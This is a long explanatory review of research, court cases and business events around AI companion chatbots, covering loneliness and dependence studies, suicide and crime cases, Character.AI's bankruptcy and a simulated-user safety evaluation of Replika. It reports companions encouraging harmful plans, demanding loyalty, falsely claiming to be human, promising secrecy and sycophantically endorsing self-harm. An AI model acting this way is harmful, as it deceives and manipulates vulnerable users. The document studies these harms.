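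Among people who used the chatbot for reasons other than companionship, a typical step up in intensity of use was associated with well-being 0.30 higher in the statistical model. For people who came for companionship, that association was smaller by 0.31, which leaves almost nothing. They lacked the advantage that went with intensity in other users, but more intense use was not associated with feeling worse.

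Self-disclosure shows a clearer negative pattern among users who came for companionship. For them, a typical increase in disclosure went with well-being about 0.30 lower, compared with 0.08 higher among other users. Between people, confiding usually goes with closeness and better well-being. The pattern may differ for companionship users because a chatbot can't confide in return, so they open up without gaining a relationship.

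Another explanation is that unhappy people have more to disclose. Of the high-disclosure conversations, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. One user described foster parents who had called them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". That user's unhappiness probably led to the request, rather than the other way around. Both findings also depend on roughly 133 people who chose companionship on the survey question, and neither was statistically clear when the researchers identified companionship in other ways.

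People with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to confide in them. The link was weak, and all the personal characteristics in the model together explained only about 3% of the variation in who sought companionship. Many people with friends also seek it. People with small networks had much lower well-being, and chatbot companionship did not seem to make up the difference.

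Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with smaller networks, but the figures in the paper suggest the opposite. For someone whose network was well below average in size, a step up in intensity was associated with well-being about 0.36 higher, compared with 0.14 for someone whose network was well above average. The researchers think this shows that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends, but it could equally mean that heavy use does more for people who have few. A one-time survey can't determine which interpretation is right. People with small networks still had lower well-being overall.

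### The same users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later to see how such relationships develop. Of the 439 who answered the follow-up, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

Intense use tended to last. People who used chatbots intensely at the start were also more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later, whatever their original purpose. For example, someone who installs Character.AI for entertainment may end up telling a character about her divorce.

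Companion use at the start of the study did not directly predict well-being a year later. People who were still heavily engaged at the second survey had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. The researchers see this as evidence that time with a companion displaces time with people.

The effect is small. In their model, someone whose typical intensity was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations of well-being. Multiplying the two gives a well-being loss of less than 0.03 standard deviations from reduced time with people, which one person would hardly notice.

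On these estimates, reduced in-person contact explains about three-tenths of the link with lower well-being, although the paper's abstract says it "mainly explained" the link. The remaining part, about 0.06, was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero.

A more basic problem is the order of events, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use. If a user's closest friend moved abroad in the spring, she might have both less company and more time for Character.AI by the summer, and the data would look just as if the chatbot had displaced in-person contact. Nearly 63% of the original participants had also dropped out, most of them because they had left the website that recruited them and could not be reached. The researchers adjusted only for differences they could measure.

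### How relief and harm can both be true

Suppose the woman who talks to Adrian has a loneliness score of 40 out of 100 most evenings, and an hour with him lowers it to 33 (these numbers are invented). She enjoys this enough to skip the pub quiz on Thursdays. After some months her friends stop inviting her, and by the following year her usual score is 50. An hour with Adrian still lowers it by seven points, to 43. A researcher who tested her before and after any conversation would correctly find that Adrian helps, while one who tested her once a year would correctly find that she is getting lonelier. Because each conversation still helps, she would have good reason to open the app every evening.

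The result depends on what Adrian replaces. A housebound man with no visitors gives up very little by talking to a companion at nine in the evening and may gain a lot, while the woman gives up the quiz. The short experiments fit this account. Talking to Jessie looked much better than being alone and about as good as talking to a stranger, but over a longer period a human peer did better than a chatbot.

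Relief could also do harm, because the discomfort of loneliness pushes people to contact others. If Adrian eases that discomfort every night, the woman may keep putting off ringing her sister. This is plausible, but none of these trials tested it directly.

Loneliness and chatbot use probably each increase the other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research that followed people over time. Loneliness seemed to lead to more use of chatbots for company, and that use seemed to lead to more loneliness later. But when the researchers looked at how socially connected people felt, rather than how lonely, more chatbot use did not lead to a later decline in connection. They called their analyses exploratory and urged caution.

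If isolation leads people to use companions and that use deepens their isolation, the two effects form a loop, and even small effects could add up over years. The loop may also weaken if a user gets bored, as the 108 people who had left Character.AI perhaps did, or meets someone. The average user in the year-long study did not become severely isolated, though an average can hide a few people who did.

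### How researchers measure dependence

Researchers measure dependence by giving users questionnaires, reading conversations, and collecting users' own accounts. These methods give very different impressions of how common dependence is.

The questionnaires in the four-week ChatGPT trial measured emotional dependence separately from problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life. After one week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average for problematic use was lower. Another questionnaire, LLM-D12, separates reliance on a chatbot for tasks from reliance on it as a relationship. This distinction matters because someone who panics when ChatGPT goes down on the day of a deadline depends on it for work, not companionship.

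Nguyen and colleagues looked for dependence in donated conversations rather than through questionnaires, which rely on people noticing their own dependence. They treat reliance as ordinary and call it overreliance only when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces users' ability to make their own decisions.

Their figure of 63.2% for related behaviour is less alarming than it sounds because it includes milder signs. The most widespread was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, such as by asking it about its "life as a spy". Talking about one's private life was also common. Stronger signs were much rarer. Of the 114 histories, 16 showed users depending on the chatbot for comfort, five showed someone saying they didn't need to talk to other people, and one showed compulsive returning. The behaviour was also concentrated in a few people, with five histories containing 61% of the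 messages in which it appeared.

The 10.5% in which the team found harm needs similar care because the team counted dependency as a harm. The coders found dependency in six histories, so overreliance and harm overlap partly by definition. Many histories were also short, so the coders may have missed some harm.

Teenagers' accounts show what serious dependence can feel like. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from people aged 13 to 17. The writers described comfort and a chance to explore who they were, but also trouble at school and companions that had replaced friends. Many knew the character was artificial and still felt guilt or obligation towards it. The researchers searched specifically for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the study can't be used to estimate how common these experiences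 are among teenagers. The model's age estimates were good but not perfect.

There is no agreed score for when use becomes dependence. A practical test would look at what happens when the companion is unavailable for an ordinary reason, such as a weekend without a signal, and at what the user has given up. A user who misses the companion but enjoys the weekend anyway is fond of it. If she drives home early to talk to it, and has done so before, she is probably dependent. Hours of use alone are a poor guide, because a novelist might spend all day with her characters without being dependent on them.

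### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Some users are sure they are addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* includes a post from one who kept deleting and redownloading the app. Other activities made their chest hurt, and only chatting relieved the stress. Two people dreamt that they had relapsed, and one woke up believing that a streak of days without AI was over.

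The researchers compared such accounts with psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction. Of the 197 posts and comments that reported any symptom, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts and 32% described conflict with work, study or other activities. Relapse appeared in 23%, withdrawal in 19% and use to change one's mood in 14%. The symptoms the team reported do not include the sixth component, tolerance, which is the need for increasing use to get the same effect.

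These percentages describe people who had already decided they had a problem and were posting about it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) has the same limitation. It found that trouble with self-regulation was the most common kind of concern, at about 39% of categorised posts, but one of its two forums was r/ChatbotAddiction, where people would be expected to post about that concern.

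Gaming disorder is the closest recognised diagnosis to companion dependence. The World Health Organization's classification requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority for it over other activities, and continued play despite harm, normally over 12 months. Some of the Reddit posts fit the first three requirements well. A single post can't establish how long the problem has lasted, and nobody has followed a group of companion users for a year to see how many would meet all four.

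Chatbot addiction isn't an established disorder, and critics argue that there is too little evidence of serious impairment to use the term, which they say treats an ordinary enthusiasm as an illness. But someone who keeps trying and failing to stop using a chatbot, and is failing at school because of it, has a problem whatever it is called. Calling it an addiction may help them find others who have stopped.

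A bigger objection is that one word covers different problems. The same study found 125 cases of escapist role-play, 86 of attachment to a companion and 13 of endless questioning and research. Twenty-two of the role-players described a history of maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with life. Difficulty managing emotions was about twice as common among those attached to a companion. Someone who can't stop inventing plots might benefit from taking up writing, and the researchers found some sign that such substitutes work better for role-players. A woman who can't sleep until Adrian has forgiven her probably needs something else. "Dependence" is the safer word for her case because it describes what is happening without implying a diagnosis or a single treatment.

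### When a character changes or disappears

A company can alter or withdraw a companion overnight, and some users react as they would to a death. The best-known case is from early 2023, when Replika restricted erotic role-play. Companions that users had talked to for months began refusing sexual advances or changing the subject.

The newer case involves a general assistant. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and users attached to GPT-4o's manner protested. De Freitas describes research by his team that compared Reddit posts from before and after each change. Both changes angered users, but the one at Replika produced more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion altogether. Among users of both products, attachment was linked to poor mental health and to wanting the old version back.

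The comparison suggests that a relationship with a named companion makes such a loss worse, although the two events differed in other ways. Replika users lost a form of intimacy as well as a personality. Most people on ChatGPT forums presumably used it for work, which would make any grief among the others less visible in the average.

Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of people who used Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. The users described the closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Smaller disruptions can hurt too. The teenagers' posts include distress over outages, forgotten memories and changes to the underlying model. In one of the adult conversations, a user told Replika about a spouse's infidelity, and it responded by asking the user's name. The user angrily told it to pretend to be human "for once".

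Grief of this kind shows that the attachment was real to the user, but it doesn't show that the attachment was unhealthy. People also grieve for dogs, and that doesn't mean they shouldn't have had one. Unlike a dog's death, though, the loss of an AI companion can result from a business decision. A company that encourages people to treat its product as a partner makes this loss possible and can then cause it with a software update, sometimes for good reasons.

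This complicates efforts to make volatile characters safer. If an update removed Adrian's jealousy, the woman might be relieved to have a kinder boyfriend, but she might also feel that the company had killed the old one. There is no research on how people react when a cruel character becomes kind, and the Replika case is a poor guide because its users lost something they liked.

### Does the companion's emotional style matter?

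Nearly all of these findings concern companionship in general. Only the few studies that changed the chatbot's manner while keeping other things the same are relevant to character scripts.

De Freitas and colleagues found that a caring companion relieved loneliness more than an assistant that showed no empathy or a simple chatbot that could do only basic tasks. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard, which mattered more than how competently the chatbot conversed. This is good evidence that warmth helps in the short term, and it helps explain why people confide in a character whose warmth is scripted.

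The four-week ChatGPT trial compared a neutral, professional voice with a more expressive, responsive one. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, and the expressive voice did at least as well as the neutral one on dependence. This suggests that an emotional chatbot need not be addictive.

This result is shaky. The voices also made people use ChatGPT for longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with 4.4 with text. Adjusting for time means comparing someone who spoke for six minutes with someone who typed for six. Six minutes was typical for the engaging voice but unusually long for text, so the typist was probably keener on ChatGPT to begin with. The adjustment therefore undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The differences were also small, and the researchers tested many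 of them.

A less noticed result is more relevant to volatile characters. Automated software judged that the engaging voice ignored the user's boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. Fang and colleagues suggest that this may be because people speaking aloud get cut off before they finish. That would make it a technical fault rather than a personality trait, but a user who has just asked for space may not be able to tell the difference.

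Kirk and colleagues changed the emotional style most precisely. They adjusted a model's internal numbers to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly, a method related to the one Lu and colleagues used to keep a model near its assistant persona. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but grew more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate relationship-seeking was the most appealing and produced the most attachment. A month of use brought no measurable improvement in psychological or social health.

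Addiction researchers often see people want something more while enjoying it less. This pattern is the strongest experimental sign so far that a companion's manner can create a need. It also suggests that the character users find hardest to leave may be mildly affectionate rather than "CRAZY IN LOVE", the phrase used in Ani's prompt. An intense character may put many people off within a day.

None of these experiments tested a jealous or threatening companion. They compared warm, emotional companions with cooler ones. Adrian alternates between warmth and coldness, and the woman has to do something to regain his warmth. His affection might relieve her loneliness, as Jessie's did, but his sulking might cancel that relief or make her need it more. An average of the two effects would not predict how a given evening with him would affect her.

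## What do the deaths, crimes and lawsuits establish?

No ethics committee would let researchers test a possessive character on suicidal teenagers, so the gravest claims about companions rest on individual cases, some with much better evidence than others. The strongest evidence is a judge's findings after hearing experts who disagree. Published messages are good evidence of what a character wrote, though someone chose which ones to publish. Journalists can check a family's account against documents, but nobody cross-examines their sources. The weakest evidence is a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, because it contains only one side's allegations.

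### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence because the right sentence depended on Chail's state of mind. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the judge's findings on that evidence.

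Chail had joined Replika on 2 December and created a companion called Sarai. Three days later he told her that he was an assassin and asked whether she still loved him. When he asked whether she thought he was mad or delusional, she said no. On 22 December he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and she reassured him that this would be all right. Two days later she agreed that they would be united in death.

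But Sarai also told Chail that his purpose was to live and that she wanted to prevent his death. When he asked whether her love was only programming, she replied that she was "a robot through and through", and the next day she said their love was real. Chail told police he gave himself up because he remembered her saying his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. The same character reassured him about an assassination and later helped to stop it. A model playing a devoted girlfriend might well do both, since such a girlfriend would support his plans and not want him to die.

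The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was lonely and naive but not psychotic, and still able to recognise that he was talking to an AI. The two who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he was psychotic. One of them, Dr Brown, considered him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Blackwood similarly thought the chatbot's supportive replies may have strengthened Chail's intentions.

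Hilliard found that Chail became psychotic no earlier than September and was psychotic by Christmas Day. He also found that Chail was deluded in believing that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. Chail had heard a female voice since he was sexually abused as a child, and he told hospital staff that the voice and the app were the same person. Hilliard thought it reasonably possible that imaginary friends from that time had returned in a new form as Chail lost touch with reality. In hospital, Chail continued to experience Sarai until he took antipsychotic medication.

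The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. In early 2021 he applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family, and Hilliard was sure he was not psychotic at that time. He bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Torous's description of the chatbot as a "co-author" therefore fits Chail's last few weeks of preparation better than the plan itself.

Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, with a further five years on licence, and ordered him to stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed. Hilliard did not decide how much Sarai had contributed to the crime. The company that makes Replika was not a party to the case, so it had no chance to defend its product in court.

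### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. The fullest official account is the *Order* (2025) in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether her lawsuit could go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order does not establish that they are.

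According to the complaint, Sewell talked mainly to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one based on Daenerys Targaryen. He became withdrawn, gave up basketball and did worse at school. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

Some of the messages resemble Adrian's. Daenerys asked Sewell to "stay loyal to me" and not to entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women. In the same conversation he told her that the world was cruel and that he would keep living so that they could be together again. That hope might give a lonely boy a reason to stay alive, but the reason depended on a character and on a reunion outside his life.

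In his last messages, Sewell promised to come home to the chatbot, and it replied that he should do so as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it answered, "please do my sweet king". Someone who read only those lines might think of a soldier returning to his queen, and nothing in them would particularly lead a model continuing a romance to process them differently. Garcia's lawyers could answer that Sewell had talked about suicide before and that the company should have built an app that took this into account. The dispute is partly about how much of a conversation a company's safeguards should cover.

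Garcia (2025) told a US Senate hearing that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Her testimony is valuable as a parent's account, but she learned of her son's relationship with the character only after he died. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes her son's breakdown as "closely tied to" that relationship. His family also alleged this, but no court has ruled on it.

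### Speech or product

Character.AI and the other defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. She dismissed one claim and let the others continue.

| Issue | What the defendants argued | Ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Users have a right to receive the characters' words | The company may rely on its users' rights, but the judge was not ready to call the words speech |
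| Product liability | The app is a service, not a product | It is a product where a claim concerns the app's design, but not where it concerns ideas expressed in the app |
| Duty of care | They had no special relationship with Sewell | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Google's role | Google did not make or distribute the app | The claims against Google could continue |
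| Intentional infliction of distress on Garcia | Nobody aimed outrageous conduct at her | Dismissed |

The free-speech argument, based on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, matters most because it could have ended the case. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts have regularly dismissed such claims against media and technology companies, even when the plaintiffs blamed the speech for a young person's suicide or a killing committed by one. The order cites precedents for this, in which courts refused to treat the content of a video game or of *Dungeons & Dragons* as a defective product.

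Conway replied that the company had pointed to other protected media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" are like them. Speech communicates an idea, and she doubted that anyone had chosen the ideas in a reply that a model generates. She drew on a hypothetical from Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. A website's owners express a view when they decide to remove certain opinions, but it is less clear that a person has expressed anything when the owners tell an AI to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine what is hateful.

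*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". The criticism has some merit, because users can value words that no particular person chose, and the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or hear things. If AI-generated text had no protection, a government could ban chatbots from criticising it. But Conway left open whether AI-generated text is protected, saying she was not prepared to decide the issue so early.

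Volatile characters make her reasoning harder to apply. Someone at xAI wrote that Ani was "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". Because a person chose what the character should express, Ani's jealousy looks more like speech than an ordinary chatbot reply does. But that person was also deciding how a product should treat its customers, which makes the jealousy look more like design. On Character.AI, another user could make that choice, though the complaint alleged that custom characters depend mainly on the company's model.

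Garcia complained about the app's content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also alleged that its design was defective because it did not check ages, programmed characters to imitate human mannerisms and gave users no way to exclude indecent material. Conway let the product claims continue so far as they arose from design, reasoning that the alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible. A company could object that this lets a plaintiff relabel any complaint about words as a complaint about software. Still, some of the defects Garcia alleged have nothing to do with expressing an opinion, since an age check, for example, does not restrict what a character can say.

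### Causation after a suicide

A civil plaintiff in the United States normally has to show that the defendant's conduct probably contributed substantially to the harm, but not that it was the only cause. This is harder in suicide cases because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are seldom responsible. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a defendant is not liable for a suicide unless it had a legal duty to the person. Hospitals often have such a duty because they have custody of their patients.

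Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of Sewell, but she succeeded at this stage under a broader rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk has a duty to reduce it. Conway wrote that releasing Character.AI to the public could create such a risk, and that the complaint contained many allegations that the defendants knew of it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the court could not consider evidence of any corrective steps Google took after its employees raised concerns about an earlier model. A trial could have produced a considerably different account.

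As well as a duty, Garcia would have had to prove that the app's design led to the conversations and that the conversations led to Sewell's suicide. The first is fairly easy, because the Daenerys chatbot could not have written to him without the app. The second would have meant comparing the timing of his chats with his grades, sleep and mood, and checking whether the decline began before he downloaded Character.AI. A defence expert could have pointed to his diagnoses and to his parents' confiscation of his phone five days before he died. Garcia's expert could have answered that heavy use of the app explained both.

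In her claim that the company failed to warn parents, she alleged that she would have stopped Sewell using the app if she had known the dangers. This claim would not have required proof that any particular message influenced him, but she would still have needed to show that he would probably have survived if he had stopped using it.

No jury considered any of this. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the two sides agreed to settle, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the agreement also included the founders and that the defendants settled four other cases. The filings contained no admission of liability, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google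 and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

The settlement is weak evidence about causation. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and bring weeks of news coverage of a grieving mother. The settlement also left Conway's order as one trial judge's decision, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

The settlements covered the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Three lawsuits filed in Colorado and New York in September 2025 involved a suicide, a suicide attempt and sexual content, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. One was filed by the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in Colorado and had confided in a character called Hero. They alleged that she told Hero about suicidal thoughts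 and that the app did not direct her to help. The alleged failure was a friendly character's inaction, unlike the possessive character's demands in Garcia's complaint.

### Thongbue Wongbandue and the man who talked to Eliza

Two adult deaths are known mainly through journalism. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, had been cognitively impaired since a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York who was actually "Big sis Billie", a companion persona created by Meta that chatted with him on Facebook Messenger.

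The family shared the messages with Jeff Horwitz, who investigated the case for Reuters. Billie flirted with Wongbandue, repeatedly told him she was real, and gave him an address where they could meet. His wife and daughter tried to stop him from going. He fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Horwitz reported that Meta declined to comment on the death. Meta said that Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity whose likeness it had used for the original version of the character. Internal guidelines that Horwitz obtained did not prohibit chatbots from telling users they were real or suggesting a meeting. The chat carried a notice that AI had generated the messages, but that is little protection for a man with failing judgement when the character keeps telling him it is real.

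The causal argument is simpler here than in a suicide, because Wongbandue would almost certainly have stayed home that evening if Billie had not invited him. His fall was an accident, and it is disputable whether Meta should have foreseen something like it. But a false invitation to an impaired man carries obvious dangers, such as getting lost or being robbed. Billie was affectionate throughout, so the case is evidence about deception by a friendly persona.

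The other case is closer to Adrian. In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a father in his thirties who had become extremely anxious about climate change. For six weeks he had confided in Eliza, a character on Chai. His widow showed the newspaper messages in which Eliza suggested that he loved her more than his wife and said they would live together in paradise. The widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. After his death, Chai began showing users who discussed suicide a message about getting help.

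This is the clearest published example of a companion expressing jealousy to someone who then died, but it is hard to check because the newspaper protected the man's identity and no court examined the chats. He was already severely anxious before his six weeks with Eliza, so the character may have worsened an existing crisis, but the messages alone aren't enough to determine by how much.

### Kentucky's allegations

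Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. In October, Coleman's office released previously redacted passages, which contain the most disturbing and least tested allegations about hostile characters.

*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes three examples from 2025. One character allegedly insulted a user worried about their weight and recommended dangerous dieting. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm to go further. In March 2025 somebody emailed the company's help centre to report a character that had mocked a user as a mentally ill child and urged suicide. If the email is genuine, the company received at least one direct warning,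 which would be relevant to whether it could foresee harm.

The only vulnerability these excerpts show is a user's distress. The complaint says that some of the users were children but doesn't give the ages of those in the excerpts. It is also unclear what came before each message, whether anyone had scripted the characters to be cruel, and what the users did afterwards. A user may have asked for a bully in a school drama, which would explain the tone but would be a poor excuse for encouraging a distressed child to self-harm.

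Character.AI has since restricted minors' chats and added crisis tools. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't, which is mildly reassuring about the newer version but doesn't show what happened in 2025. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy four days after Reuters reported the unredacted passages.

### The bankruptcy and the auction

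On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits were therefore one cause among several. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which could have bankrupted it even without the lawsuits.

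Disney offered $20 million early on to license some of the technology, but not the app or its users' chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid for the app. Dupré reports that it was one day old when Character.AI named it as the opening bidder, at $10 million, and that the company tried to keep its backer secret. The judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

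Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at over $32 million. Reports of a $24.7 million sale count only the cash part. The sale isn't final. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to hear arguments about it on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month. If it falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app.

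### What the sale may mean for people with claims

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, so that creditors don't race one another for its money. Governments can usually continue cases that enforce public-protection laws, though they can't simply collect a fine. Kentucky may therefore still be able to seek a ruling, but the ruling would achieve less against a company that has sold its business.

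The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, a family whose child was harmed in 2025 generally couldn't sue the new owner for it. The family would have to claim against what remains of the old company, alongside landlords, suppliers and other creditors. But after General Motors went bankrupt, an appeals court let some car owners sue the new company because they had not received proper notice of the sale. A teenager who has not yet connected an injury to the app might try a similar argument.

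Character.AI may not have enough money to pay everyone it owes. The two winning bids include $44.7 million in cash, while KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports estimated liabilities of $50 million to $100 million. At the reported rate, the company would also lose more than $20 million between the filing and the end of December. People with injury claims are usually unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy.

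The pause normally protects only the bankrupt company, and Google is not bankrupt. Future plaintiffs therefore have a strong reason to argue, as Garcia did, that Google helped build the product. The new owner would be responsible for what its characters write after it takes over.

### What happens to the chats

Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia have objected to the sale of user data. By their count, the original proposal covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also include location information and Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. The states said the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests.

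Few companies hold such revealing information. A shop might have a record that a woman bought a book about divorce, but her conversations with Adrian show why she is thinking of one, what frightens her and which reproach makes her apologise. Those details would be very useful to someone who wanted to manipulate her. There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs intends to do so, but a privacy rule should protect users whatever a buyer intends.

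Users may also have confided because a character promised secrecy. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The model had no control over what the company did with the data, so the promise gave users no protection. Whether a company should have to keep its characters' promises is another version of the question Conway left open.

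Character.AI says it is not selling the data to a data broker. The buyer will run the app, and users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. In its December statement, the company added that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. That is a substantial concession if the judge makes it binding, but it probably won't cover a 15-year-old who registered as an adult unless the company has worked out her real age. The company also didn't say in the statement what will happen to the excluded accounts.

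Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the earlier $10 million deal would end promises about users' privacy when it closed. The attorneys general want the buyer to be bound by Character.AI's existing privacy commitments. At their urging, the court appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman to assess the sale. The ombudsman withdrew an objection to Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder after the bidder named its backer, but the withdrawal did not settle how the bidder may use the chats.

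Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because they may derive from data the company had no right to collect. A model trained on children's conversations could still reflect them after every account was deleted, so excluding the accounts doesn't fully address his concern. But a long delay could also hurt users, because Character.AI said it would close the app if nobody bought it, and people attached to a character could lose it overnight, as some Soulmate users did.

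Adults who don't want to wait for the ruling can already export their chats or delete their accounts. But a user in love with a character would have to give up the relationship to protect her privacy, and the chatbot may produce messages asking her to stay.

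## Which protections work for vulnerable users?

No published trial appears to show that a safeguard on a companion app makes vulnerable users healthier or safer. Some safeguards have good indirect evidence. The easiest of these to implement is having the character let users leave when they say goodbye. Other safeguards, such as regular reminders that the character is a machine, became law with little evidence that they work.

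### What happened to nine simulated users

Researchers can use a language model to play the patient and look for dangerous replies without putting a real patient at risk. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine simulated users, two each with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. A clinical psychologist picked the descriptions, and software checked every message and triggered a rewrite if it didn't suit the person or the scene.

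Each simulated user had a paid Replika account with a boyfriend or girlfriend companion, and began with about 40 exchanges of small talk before going through nine scenarios. Four tested risks specific to the user's condition, such as a vow to skip meals, and five were the same for everyone, such as sharing bank details. There were 25 different scenarios across all users. GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or not, and its labels matched the researchers' on 86.8% of a sample of 250 replies.

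The paper reports an overall harm rate of 15.2%, though its figures for the five groups imply a rate of about 14.2%. Both rates include the small talk, which was nearly all harmless. In the scenarios alone, the rate was about 18% and varied greatly.

| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Extreme exercise after eating (eating disorder) | 62.5% |
| Nightly drinking to manage flashbacks (trauma) | 56.2% |
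| Sexual role-play with a knife (all users) | 48.6% |
| Withdrawing from other people (depression) | 46.9% |
| Re-enacting a past trauma (trauma) | 28.1% |
| Scratching oneself to cope (depression) | 6.2% |
| Active suicidal thoughts (depression) | 0% |
| All four anxiety scenarios | 0% |

Most of this harm came from Replika's agreeable replies. About 91% of its replies supported or mirrored what the user had said, and only 1.4% set a boundary. It told a depressed user, "You don't need anyone else," and offered to help a traumatised user keep up her nightly drinking. Agreement also brings people back. One of the young women Chen and Hiniker interviewed turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to agree.

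The percentages are unreliable because each figure for a single condition comes from only two conversations, and one agreeable reply near the start could have led to a dozen more. The knife scenario also produced nearly a third of all the harmful replies, and some adults would call the scenario dark fiction between consenting parties. The eating-disorder results are harder to dismiss, because Replika promised to support a user's plan to eat nothing the next day.

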